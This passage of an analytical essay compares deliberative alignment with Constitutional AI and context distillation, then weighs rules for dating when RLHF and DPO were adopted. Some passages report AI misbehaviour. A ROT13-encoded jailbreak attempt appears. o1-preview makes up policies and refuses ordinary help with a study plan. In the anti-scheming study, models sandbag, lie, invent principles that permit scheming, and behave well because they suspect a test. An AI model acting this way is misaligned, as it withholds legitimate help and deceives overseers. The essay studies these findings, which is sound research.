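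OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the announcement of the paper, gives an example in which a user writes in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The message asks for an untraceable way to handle payments for a porn site, so that the police can't find the owner. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, refers to its policy against helping with wrongdoing, identifies the encoding as a trick, and refuses.

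People write the specification and evaluate the finished model, but they write none of the reasoning or answers in the safety training data. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because, as models improve, fewer people will be qualified to label their answers.

It may seem odd that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning that the judge never reads. RLHF's formula for the optimal policy shows how this could happen, assuming that the training includes a KL penalty. Write $c$ for the reasoning and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model after fine-tuning:

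$$\pi^*(c,y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(c,y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model recalls the right rule for 80% of harmful requests. It refuses 90% of the time when it recalls the rule and 40% when it doesn't, so it refuses 80% overall. If the judge scores a refusal one point higher than compliance and $\beta$ is 0.5, reinforcement learning raises the refusal rate to 97%. Recall also rises, from 80% to 88%, because reasoning that mentions the rule is more likely to end in a refusal. But the share of refusals that mention the rule stays at 90%, since every refusal gets the same reward. Under this formula, reinforcement learning favours reasoning that leads to good answers, while the fine-tuning stage determines which reasoning accompanies a given answer.

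### How o1 compared with GPT-4o

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December, so all three reached users before the paper came out. OpenAI's *o1 system card* for the September models already described them as able to reason about safety policies in context. The December version, OpenAI's *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), attributes this ability to deliberative alignment and compares the models with GPT-4o, which does not write a chain of thought before replying. An automated grader scored the replies:

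| Evaluation | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe replies: standard requests | 99% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Avoids unsafe replies: harder requests | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92% |
| Avoids unsafe replies: toxic conversations with real users | 94.5% | 97.1% | 98% |
| Avoids unsafe replies: requests with images | 99% | – | 96% |
| Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94% |
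| Answers harmless requests with images | 48% | – | 96% |

The largest safety gain was on the harder requests, where unsafe replies fell from 29% to 8%. On requests with images, o1 answered twice as many harmless ones as GPT-4o but also gave more unsafe replies. The full o1 was not consistently better than the preview, as it did slightly worse on the harder requests and refused more harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

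OpenAI also compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two public tests. One contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. It counts only the most effective 10% of attacks on each request. OpenAI reported that o1 combined resistance and helpfulness better than any of the other models. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people had designed those jailbreaks for models without deliberative alignment. New attacks could target the reasoning itself.

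None of these comparisons isolates the method's effect. o1 differs from GPT-4o in its underlying model as well as its safety training, and OpenAI kept its earlier safeguards, including training on refusals. The paper's ablations are more informative because they separate the two training stages. Guan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning gives the model a strong starting point for safety reasoning, which reinforcement learning then refines.

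The system card also shows that a model can misremember its rules. OpenAI had GPT-4o check about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses to synthetic prompts, along with the reasoning behind them, for deception. It flagged 180, and in 91 of those o1-preview had made up a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one example, o1 refused to help with a study plan for a university application on the grounds that this would be cheating. Such cases made up about one in a thousand responses, but GPT-4o was checking for deception and may have missed invented rules that had other effects.

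### The dispute over Constitutional AI

The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan called the method Constitutional AI applied to o1. Boaz Barak, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, replied that the two were fundamentally different. He argued that in Constitutional AI, the model that answers users learns from a prompt with a good and a bad response. Even if a constitution determines which response is good, the model never learns the constitution's text or how to reason about it in a particular case. Barak described the difference as "basically system 1 vs system 2", the psychologists' terms for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

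OpenAI's announcement makes the same contrast and also presents deliberative alignment as the first method that gives a model the actual wording of its safety rules and trains it to think them through when it answers. According to the announcement, earlier methods, including Constitutional AI, used specifications "only to generate training labels".

Early in 2025, Scott Alexander took a position between the two in Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*. He described the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought" and a straightforward extension of existing technology, but he agreed with Barak about what it added. In his account, Constitutional AI trained a model to pick the best choice, and deliberative alignment also trains it to think carefully first.

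OpenAI's description of Constitutional AI leaves out the supervised stage, in which a principle guides each revision but does not appear in the fine-tuning data. The principles therefore shape the training examples as well as the labels. Deliberative alignment's first stage similarly generates good replies with the rules in the prompt, then removes the rules from the prompt for training. But OpenAI keeps the reasoning and trains the model to reproduce it, whereas Bai and colleagues discarded the critiques and trained only on the final replies.

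That difference could matter a good deal. Barak argues that a model that can reason about its rules will apply them in situations its training never covered, such as requests in another language or in code. The ROT13 example fits this argument. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) also notes that numerous studies have found that models trained only to refuse harmful requests struggle with unfamiliar jailbreaks. This supports Barak's account of the problem, but it doesn't show that Constitutional AI applied to a reasoning model would have the same weakness.

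### Context distillation and the claim to be first

Deliberative alignment's first stage has an older source. Guan and colleagues say that they built their dataset using *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave as if a certain text were in its prompt when the text is no longer there. Anthropic researchers introduced the technique three years earlier. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted the benefits of a long prompt without the space and computing time it takes up. Their training minimizes

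$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\;\|\;p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt text, $p_0(X \mid C)$ is the original model's probability for further text $X$ given $C$, and $p_\theta(X)$ is the new model's probability for $X$ without $C$. The loss is zero when the new model gives the same probabilities without the prompt as the original model does with it.

Distilling a prompt is different from fine-tuning on it. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list makes a model more likely to write such lists, but it won't predict 64 straight away. Similarly, fine-tuning on a rulebook mainly teaches a model to write rulebooks, while distillation teaches it to act as though the rulebook were in its prompt.

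Deliberative alignment's first stage fits the same formula. If $S$ is the specification and the researchers keep every sample, ordinary fine-tuning on the saved reasoning and replies minimizes, up to a constant,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(c,y \mid S,x)\;\|\;\pi_\theta(c,y \mid x)\big)$$

The specification takes the place of $C$, and the reasoning and reply take the place of $X$. In practice the judge discards poor samples, so the model learns to imitate only the original model's better samples.

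The 2021 work does not refute OpenAI's claim to be first, because nobody taught its distilled model a safety specification or trained it to reason about one. The prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. It contained no written rules, and none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The distilled model learned to behave like that assistant, which worked almost as well as keeping the conversations in the prompt. Contractors who compared the two models preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

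The claim is narrower than it sounds, however, because it combines two steps. The formula works for any text, so Askell and colleagues could have applied it to a list of rules. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), first posted a month before OpenAI's paper, explores System-2 Alignment, an approach similar to the second step. Its experiments include fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on open models, and suggest that encouraging a model to analyse requests carefully makes it safer. The paper was revised several times, so some of those experiments may date from after November 2024. Analysing a request carefully also falls short of recalling a developer's rules. OpenAI can fairly claim the combination, in which the model learns the rules by imitating its own reasoning about them.

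### The four tests applied

The table compares deliberative alignment with the two earlier Anthropic methods.

| Test | Compared with Constitutional AI | Compared with context distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Fails: reasoning replaces self-revision, and direct scoring replaces comparisons | Passes, and adds a judge and reinforcement learning |
| Objective | Passes only for final replies, with the same judge and starting model | Fails: filtering and reinforcement learning move the optimum |
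| Purpose | Passes | Passes in part: a shorter prompt is a side benefit |
| Descent | Influence likely, dependence not shown | Passes |

The components of Constitutional AI are written principles, self-revision, a reward model fitted mainly to AI comparisons on harm, and reinforcement learning against that model. Deliberative alignment keeps the written principles and the reinforcement learning. Under the patent rule, its judge is a reasonable counterpart to the feedback model and reward model, because it also turns written principles into a score. Reasoning is a weaker counterpart to self-revision. Both help produce replies that follow the rules, but they do so in different ways, since revision happens only while the researchers are making training data, whereas the finished o1 reasons every time it answers.

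I think Alexander's description goes too far in suggesting that the change was obvious to anyone who had a reasoning model. If it was obvious, the German patent question would favour treating it as a routine substitution. But the obvious way to apply Constitutional AI to o1 would be to have an AI judge compare o1's final answers. That would not require putting the specification in the prompt, saving the reasoning and then removing the specification, as deliberative alignment does.

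If the judge scores only final replies, RLHF's formula for the optimal policy applies to those replies unchanged, because summing over all possible reasoning removes the reasoning from the formula. Constitutional AI would therefore end with the same replies if it used the same starting model and its reward model gave the same scores. But most of what distinguishes deliberative alignment is trained into that starting model during fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods' objectives from the same starting model removes the difference that the test is supposed to measure.

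The **purpose** test is much easier to apply. Deliberative alignment and Constitutional AI both aim to make a model follow written principles without human labels on harm, and to avoid needless refusals. Mowshowitz objects that deliberative alignment uses a model to judge outputs by criteria that a model has interpreted, so an early mistake could grow through training with no human feedback to correct it. He considers the method a good way to reduce a well-meaning model's mistakes but a bad way to fix a model with the wrong goals. Much of his objection also applies to Constitutional AI.

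The deciding criterion here is **descent**, or whether the method derives from Constitutional AI. OpenAI's researchers knew Constitutional AI well enough to contrast their method with it, but OpenAI could plausibly have developed the method even if Constitutional AI had never existed, using context distillation for the first stage and its own graders for the second. OpenAI had been scoring replies with rule-based reward models since GPT-4, and Alec Helyar co-wrote both the 2024 paper on rule-based rewards and *Deliberative Alignment*.

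Deliberative alignment is therefore better treated as a new proposal from December 2024 than as an adoption of Constitutional AI. It also does not meet the intermediate description of RLHF, because its safety training uses no human comparisons. Chan's description still usefully summarizes how the method resembles earlier work, and it would be right if adoption were judged by purpose alone.

### An experiment that could settle the argument

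Chan and Barak could both be right about the procedures and still disagree about which changes matter. Two things changed between Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment. The model now reasons before it answers, and its training examples now contain the rules. Varying these separately gives four versions to compare:

| | Model answers immediately | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules guide only the judge** | Close to Constitutional AI | Constitutional AI applied to a reasoning model |
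| **Training also teaches the rules** | Rules taught, reasoning removed | Deliberative alignment |

All four versions should start from the same base model and use the same prompts, judge and amount of training. For the version without reasoning, researchers could fine-tune the model on questions and answers about the specification, along with direct replies to users. They would then test every version on jailbreaks and languages that were not in its training data.

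If the two versions that reason did equally well, Chan's description would be right on the most important point, because the improvement would come from the reasoning model and not from teaching it the rules. If teaching the rules worked just as well without reasoning, Barak's claim that reasoning is crucial in unfamiliar situations would be wrong. If deliberative alignment clearly beat both, the combination would justify its separate name.

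No one appears to have published the full comparison for a model like o1, though OpenAI's ablations come closest. Without the supervised stage, reinforcement learning would train a reasoning model that had not been given the rules, using a judge with access to them, which is nearly the version Chan described. The supervised stage was found to give the model a strong starting point, which suggests that the model would do worse without it. But removing the stage also removes the examples of good replies, so the loss could not be attributed to the missing rules alone.

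*STAR-1* (2025) describes a procedure modelled on deliberative alignment. It sets out policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and matches them to 41,000 instructions. It then uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to reason through the instructions and filters the results to about 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning open models on those examples improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and reduced reasoning ability by about 1%. The combination of written rules and reasoning evidently works outside OpenAI, but this result doesn't show how much each contributes.

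*Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that models with a switchable thinking mode were less safe with it turned on, and that harmful content can appear in the reasoning even when the final answer looks harmless. This counts against the simplest reading of Chan's phrase, that reasoning alone produces the improvement, because what the model has learned to reason about also matters.

There is also some doubt about how far the new reasoning controls behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that unsafe behaviour survives the training and traces it to the base model. Alexander compares the chain of thought to the reflections his history teacher made students write about their homework. Because the teacher graded the reflections, the students claimed to have sought out primary sources when they had used Wikipedia. He thinks o1's reasoning is more than a show, since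 current models think less well without it, but he leaves open how much it reveals. Removing the reasoning would also show how much the safe answers depend on it.

### From content rules to covert behaviour

OpenAI soon applied the procedure to other goals. For GPT-5, it built on the same two stages to train *safe completions*, replies that help the user as fully as the safety rules allow. The main change is what counts as a good answer to a risky request, so the method is clearly a variant of deliberative alignment.

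In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried the method on *scheming*. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines this as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The model's rules now prohibited lying, sabotage and *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Balesni, Schoen and colleagues, 2025) treats such covert actions as possible precursors of long-term scheming, since models may take them because of a goal in the prompt or a simple preference learned in training.

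Across 26 evaluations, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4%. Even after training, a few models invented principles that permitted scheming, and others recalled that they should not lie and then lied. The invented principles resemble the made-up policies in o1-preview's reasoning.

Apollo Research also warns that models are getting better at recognizing these situations as tests. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, so the true reduction could be smaller than thirtyfold.

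The study changes the specification but keeps the procedure, so it uses the same method, just as RLHF is still RLHF when the reward model learns a new preference. If every new specification counted as a new method, a developer would adopt a new method each time it edited its rules. The study still does not count as adoption, because it is a laboratory experiment.

### One lineage or two in 2026

By 2026 the contrast OpenAI had drawn in its announcement no longer fitted Anthropic. In January, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, much of which explains why the company wants the model to behave in certain ways. Anthropic traced its approach to Constitutional AI but described a wider use of the document. Claude still uses the constitution to rank possible replies, but now also uses it to write several kinds of training data, including material that helps it learn and understand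 the text. Anthropic has therefore added something close to the step OpenAI had called new, which is teaching the model the document itself. Anthropic's announcement did not describe OpenAI's procedure of saving the reasoning, removing the specification and fine-tuning on the result.

OpenAI has moved towards Anthropic in turn. Its Model Spec is a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and care, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, and it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. Detailed rules can fail in cases their writers did not foresee. For instance, a ban on writing attack code could stop a model from helping a teacher prepare a computer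 security exercise, while a model that has learned the purpose of the ban is more likely to handle the request sensibly.

Both companies now write long documents about good behaviour and want their models to understand them, but this similarity does not show that either method came from the other. Anthropic says its method grew out of Constitutional AI. OpenAI's grew out of context distillation and probably its own rule-based graders. The closest thing to a common source is Anthropic's 2021 paper on context distillation. OpenAI used the paper's technique, and Yuntao Bai, one of the paper's core contributors, later led the work on Constitutional AI.

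A lag study should therefore keep the two lineages separate and note their shared ancestor. Merging them would mean counting o1 as an adoption of Constitutional AI, and Claude's 2026 training as an adoption of deliberative alignment, without evidence that either company depended on the other's method. But if Anthropic said that it had begun teaching Claude the constitution's text because of OpenAI's results, its 2026 models would belong to both lineages.

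## Whether to credit the parent idea or date the variant

The four tests can show that a deployed method descends from an earlier proposal, but not which date to measure its lag from. DPO descends from RLHF, serves the same purpose and, under the right conditions, reaches the same policy. An analyst who accepts all of this can still measure the lag for Meta's July 2024 models from either the RLHF paper or the DPO paper, or decide that the models don't need a separate lag.

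| Rule | What the analyst measures | Result for Llama 3's July 2024 models |
|---|---|---|
| *Parent dating* | Each deployed variant, from a named parent proposal | About seven years |
| *Variant dating* | Each deployed variant, from its own first publication | Fourteen months |
| *Counting the lineage once* | One lag, from the parent to the first deployment of any member | No new entry, because OpenAI deployed a member in 2022 |

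### The case for parent dating

The argument for parent dating assumes that having the idea was the hard step, so the lag should begin there. Evidence from physics gives little support to that assumption. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) examined 33 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in physics between 1972 and 2024. The median wait was 38 years to observe something theorists had already predicted, but only one year to correctly explain something observed first. The prize committee may favour unusually hard experiments, which would skew the sample.

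RLHF's history is similar. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that he first wrote about the approach in 2015. He says that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 had heard the idea but thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. A defender of parent dating can reply that the parent is the 2017 paper, which included a working demonstration. That is a fair answer, but the defender must then give up the claim that the idea alone was the hard part.

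The argument's next premise is that variants are engineering. In the 1930s the anthropologist Ralph Linton similarly distinguished basic inventions, which open up new possibilities, from improving inventions, which modify an existing device. But Linton also thought that most progress came from gradual improvement, and that basic inventions grew out of a long series of improvements (Godin 2013, *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*). The 2017 paper fits that description, since it scaled up an approach that others had published.

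Engineering can also be slow. In mid-2017 Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried RLHF on LSTMs, an older kind of language model, and the results weren't promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, but the team completed it in 2019. Someone who favours parent dating can accept this and still argue that the years of engineering are part of the wait, and that leaving them out makes research look quicker than it is.

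The last premise, that ignoring the parent hides the work that made the variant possible, also applies to the parent's own predecessors. Starting in 2017 hides the work of Akrour et al., just as starting in 2023 hides Christiano's. The analyst can stop this regress by fixing a description of the method and taking the earliest publication that fits it, though the date then depends on how general the description is. A dataset could also keep the variant's date and list each method's ancestors in a separate column, but readers tend to repeat the headline number and forget the column.

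### The case for variant dating

The simplest argument for dating the variant is that nobody could have deployed DPO in 2019, because nobody had invented it. This is hard to deny, but a method can be invented before it is published. OpenAI released o1-preview three months before it published the paper on deliberative alignment, so the method plainly existed before its publication date. When the earliest documented use comes before the paper, an analyst can date the method from that use, which makes the lag zero instead of negative.

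More seriously, the lag may hardly depend on how long the idea waited. Suppose researchers publish a proposal in 2020 and a revised version every January. If a company ships the 2023 revision that July, variant dating gives a lag of six months. If it waits until July 2030 and ships that year's revision, the lag is still six months. Variant dating is reasonable if its defenders only mean to measure how quickly a finished recipe reaches users, but it doesn't show how long a new idea takes to produce benefits.

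They can also argue that the changes may be what made the idea usable. The 2019 work on language models, for example, added the KL penalty. Often, though, the original idea and the variant both need a stronger base model to work. Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2019 work at OpenAI, recalled struggling to get language models to follow instructions until the team decided to make the models stronger. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, repeats the remark in *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research. Similarly, Christiano expected debate and related methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

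The case for dating the variant depends partly on whether the unmodified parent works on the newer base model. RLHF did, since OpenAI had released models trained with it before anyone published DPO. DPO's changes made an already usable method simpler and let it run with less compute, so this argument for dating the variant is much weaker for DPO than for the 2019 version of RLHF.

There is good reason to reject a vague parent idea, since any success could be attributed to it. That objection doesn't apply to a precise parent such as the 2017 paper. Dating the variant allows the opposite abuse, because a developer can make a small change, rename the method and get a new start date. The lag then shrinks without anyone having worked faster.

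### The case for counting the lineage once

Crediting the parent idea means treating a proposal as adopted once any version of it reaches users, and treating later variants as improvements to something already in use. On this view, DPO is a better way to do what OpenAI was already doing, so its deployment isn't a second adoption. Counting each proposal once also stops a large family of methods from dominating the data. If one proposal has ten deployed variants and another has one, counting every variant gives the first proposal ten times the weight in an average.

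The comparison with refrigerators works only if the later variant improves the same thing. Online DPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons fits this condition well. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not fit because it drops people's preferences, and treating it as an upgrade would hide that it is something new. The analyst therefore has to apply the four tests before counting, to decide which methods belong to the lineage.

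Analysts can also disagree about which release was the first to use RLHF. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning on outputs that people had rated highly. In the discussion below Christiano's post, one commenter argues that this is a type of reinforcement learning if developers repeat the cycle of sampling, rating and imitating. Others object that supervised training lacks features they consider central to reinforcement learning, such as working out which earlier steps led to a good result. An analyst who accepts the broader usage can date the end of RLHF's lag to January 2022, while one who rejects it must date it to November. A ten-month difference is tolerable in a lag of five years, but a similar dispute over a shorter lag could completely change the result.

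Recording one number per lineage leaves out all information about later adopters. Someone who wants to know how RLHF spread needs a date for each company, just as the hybrid corn researchers needed one for each farmer. The rule's defenders can keep those dates in a separate dataset, as long as nobody averages them with those of the first deployments.

### A proposal too general to fail

If a researcher had published a one-page note in 2005 proposing that developers use evidence about what people want to shape the behaviour of AI systems, parent dating would give the note a lag of 17 years to InstructGPT and 19 to Llama 3. Each new success would add another long lag, and no failure would count against the note. Counting the lineage once would instead date adoption to no later than the day the note appeared, because email providers already had spam filters that learned from the messages users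 marked as junk. Variant dating would ignore the note, which is the right result here.

The note is useless as a starting point because almost anything a developer might do would count as adopting it. Before using a parent idea's date, an analyst should be able to name some methods that a developer could plausibly deploy and that would fall outside the proposal. Christiano's own broad statement of his approach passes this check, but only narrowly, because it covers so much. People, perhaps with help from AI, evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and developers train the model to produce actions that score well. The statement excludes attempts to specify human values formally, which Christiano contrasts with his approach, and the first InstructGPT models, which learned from demonstrations alone.

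### A variant whose authors never read the parent

Suppose a company's engineers develop RLHF without having read the 2017 paper or spoken to anyone who has. They publish their method and ship it three months later. Parent dating gives a lag of several years, even though the paper didn't influence their work. Counting the lineage once has the same problem if this is the lineage's first release. Variant dating gives three months, the time between the company's own proposal and its release.

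Schindler had to classify a real case of this kind. In 1967 the physicist James Bjorken predicted a pattern called scaling, which later became evidence for quarks. Experimenters at Stanford found the pattern in 1968 without expecting it, then asked Bjorken to help interpret the results. Schindler classes this as a surprise discovery because the theory existed but did not guide the experiment. The equivalent choice for an AI method is to exclude the unread paper when measuring the lag.

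Requiring that the engineers have read the paper is too strict a test of influence, however. Suppose they haven't read it but have used a rival's chatbot and heard that people's choices helped to train it. They then work out their own way of doing the same thing. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber called this *stimulus diffusion*, in which a culture picks up the idea of something from its neighbours and develops its own content for it. The engineers' method derives from RLHF through the chatbot, so parent dating is at least possible again.

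Anthropologists argued for decades about how to tell borrowing from independent invention, and their debate suggests where to look for evidence. Alexander Goldenweiser pointed out that a problem may have only a few workable solutions, so two groups can arrive at similar designs separately. Kroeber thought that separate inventions were very unlikely to match in many details. If two laboratories both fit a reward model to comparisons, each may have done so simply because it is sensible. If they also use the same odd scaling constant and the same unusual wording in their labeler instructions, one of them has probably copied.

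Two groups can find the same thing at the same time even though only one of them draws on an earlier idea. In 1932 Carl Anderson observed the positron with little theoretical guidance, while Blackett and Occhialini found evidence for it using Dirac's equation, which had predicted antimatter. It makes sense to measure a lag from Dirac's work for Blackett and Occhialini, but not for Anderson. Similarly, one company's use of a method may derive from an earlier proposal while another company's use of it does not.

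### Proposals with no single date

All three rules need a starting date, and some discoveries don't have one. Kuhn (1962) argues this using the example of oxygen in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was ordinary air with less phlogiston, a substance chemists then thought burning released. Antoine Lavoisier first called it a purer form of air, and by 1777 had concluded it was a distinct gas. But he still believed it contained a "principle of acidity" joined to caloric, a supposed substance of heat, and chemists kept the idea of caloric until the 1860s.

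Kuhn argues that discovering a new kind of thing takes time because it means recognizing both that the thing exists and what it is. Oxygen had not been discovered before 1774 and had been by about 1777, but he considers any date in between arbitrary. He allows an exception when scientists already have all the concepts they need, since they can then recognize the thing as soon as they see it. Schindler, in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, notes that Kuhn expected few priority disputes over such discoveries.

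Kuhn was writing about things in nature, but he thought the line between discovery and invention was artificial, and his distinction fits the alignment methods well. RLHF took shape gradually over several papers, whereas DPO's inventors already had the concepts they needed to state exactly what they had found. Variants can therefore be easier to date than parents, which is a practical advantage of dating the variant, separate from questions of difficulty or credit.

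In *Discoveries, When and By Whom?*, Hudson (2001) argues against Kuhn that historians can date a discovery precisely once they specify how well the discoverer had to understand it. According to Schindler, Priestley discovered oxygen by this standard because he knew enough to identify the gas. An analyst can follow Hudson by listing what a paper must contain to count as proposing RLHF. This produces a date, but critics can still dispute it by disputing what is on the list.

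The choice of a date for the parent idea matters more when the candidate dates are far apart. Kuhn could place the discovery of X-rays only between 8 November and 28 December 1895, but those seven weeks would hardly change a lag of several years. RLHF's candidate dates run from 2008 to 2019, a span longer than most lags one would measure from them, so only a range can honestly represent its starting point.

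### What RLHF research changed

Parent dating is appealing partly because it seems fair. If the 2017 work made later systems possible, it seems wrong to leave it out of the record. But how much it made possible is disputed. Christiano, who might be expected to defend its importance, guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

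He thinks the effect was small because other training methods worked nearly as well at the time, and somebody else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He still defends the work, mainly because it laid the groundwork for harder problems. Debate and recursive reward modelling both need a model that learns from an expensive judge, and he doubted that many people would study how RLHF fails before anyone had built it.

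The exchange about ChatGPT shows how hard these claims are to check. Oliver Habryka, the post's main critic in the comments, estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations. He thought people were mostly reacting to a free and convenient chat interface, and to progress they had missed since GPT-3. He put the delay from not releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, while Habryka put the acceleration from releasing it at closer to eight to sixteen.

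Critics have offered two pieces of evidence that RLHF made a large difference. The first is Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which behaved erratically and, an outsider guessed, had not been trained with RLHF. But a commenter on the post pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, which suggests that its supervised training was poor. The second comes from Ngo, who cites OpenAI's finding that labelers preferred a small InstructGPT model to one over a hundred times larger. Ngo says the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, but the InstructGPT paper made that comparison with the original GPT-3, so it doesn't test Christiano's claim about supervised learning.

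Christiano's own evidence is also inconclusive. He describes the improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 as modest, and only the later model was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. But as other commenters noted, average performance on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it, and that behavior may decide whether a company can sell it. It remains unclear how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success.

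The claim that someone else would have developed RLHF is even harder to assess. Habryka observed that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have produced RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stopped if persuaded that the work was harmful. Ngo added that the people most likely to have developed it instead were other alignment researchers, who were justifying their own work in the same way. If so, the claim was partly true because all of these researchers believed it.

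### Credit without a start date

None of this changes any date. Let $t_P$ be the date of a proposal, $t_D$ the date when a method based on it reached users, and $t_C$ the date when something equivalent would have reached them if nobody had made the proposal. Then

$$\text{adoption lag} = t_D - t_P \qquad\qquad \text{time saved} = t_C - t_D$$

Suppose the proposal dates from June 2017 and deployment from November 2022, a lag of five years and five months. If a rival would otherwise have shipped something equivalent in May 2023, the proposal saved six months. If nobody would have done so until November 2027, it saved five years. Christiano and Habryka disagree about this counterfactual date, $t_C$, which isn't part of the lag calculation.

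Credit also differs from dates because several contributors can each get full credit for the same result, while a lag needs a single start date. A commenter on Christiano's post gives the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each made the whole difference, so adding their contributions gives twice the company's impact. That is fine as an account of credit, and the same could be true of RLHF and DPO. Meta might have shipped a noticeably worse Llama 3 if either method had been missing.

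People who award credit often act as if only one contribution can receive it. In Schindler's Nobel study, every discovery needed both an observation and an explanation, but the committee honoured both experimenters and theorists in only four of the 33 cases. It gave the 2013 prize for the Higgs boson to theorists alone, and the 1984 prize for the W and Z particles to experimenters alone. Schindler argues that both contributions deserve recognition. An analyst can likewise credit both a parent idea and its variant without averaging their dates.

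Someone can also deserve credit without their work setting the date from which adoption is measured. The Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele made oxygen before Priestley, but Kuhn sets him aside because he published only after others had announced it, so his work did not affect what followed. WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let language models browse the internet, is a less extreme case. Ngo reports that ChatGPT inherited much of its code, and that a researcher on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT therefore deserves a good share of the credit for ChatGPT, but it would be odd to measure RLHF's adoption lag from WebGPT.

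RLHF can have most of the credit for DPO, but that does not mean Meta was slow to adopt DPO between 2017 and 2023, because DPO did not yet exist.

### Choosing the rule by the question

Apart from the question of credit, much of the disagreement is between people who want to know different things. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012, so its discovery took 48 years if counted from the prediction. Kuhn counts from the first observation, so for him the discovery of a predicted particle takes no time. Schindler calls Kuhn's starting point somewhat arbitrary, but the choice is less arbitrary for someone with a particular decision to make.

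| Question | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| When does a new line of research first pay off in any form? | The parent proposal | First deployment of any member |
| How fast does a finished recipe spread? | The variant's publication | Each developer's first deployment |
| How old are the ideas in current models? | The parent proposal | Release of each current model |

A funder deciding whether to support a new line of research wants to know when it will first reach users. In 2017 a funder could not have offered a grant for DPO, but could have paid for work on learning from human preferences without caring which algorithm eventually reached users. The funder therefore needs the parent idea's date and should count the lineage once, since later variants don't change when it first reached users. The funder also needs to know about lines of research that never reached users, or the typical wait will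 look too short.

A laboratory deciding whether to build its training around DPO wants to know how soon its competitors will use the same recipe, and whether the tools and expertise will be available. The years before May 2023, when DPO was published, don't help answer those questions, so the laboratory should date the variant and record each developer separately.

Dating every deployed variant from its parent idea is the least useful of the three approaches for planning, but it does answer the last question in the table. Someone could use it to check whether companies are relying on old ideas. The result does not measure a delay, though. Llama 3's seven years, for example, include a long period when OpenAI was already selling models from the same lineage.

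This answer doesn't help if the person asking can't tell which kind of proposal they have. Christiano and his co-authors presented their 2017 paper as a scaled-up version of an existing approach. A funder who accepted that description would have classed it as a variant and looked up how quickly variants reach users. The paper later became the parent that most writers cite. Anyone assessing a new proposal faces the same uncertainty and may have to plan for both lags.

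It also doesn't settle disputes about whether one method descends from another. Suppose a funder supported debate and iterated amplification in 2018 and wants to know whether that work succeeded with Claude's release in 2023. The funder needs the parent's date, but can't use it until someone decides whether Constitutional AI belongs to the lineage. Accepting success in any form doesn't remove the problem. If "any form" includes every method in which AI helps to supervise AI, it becomes nearly as hard for the proposal to fail as for the imaginary note from 2005.

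## How the choice changes the measured lag

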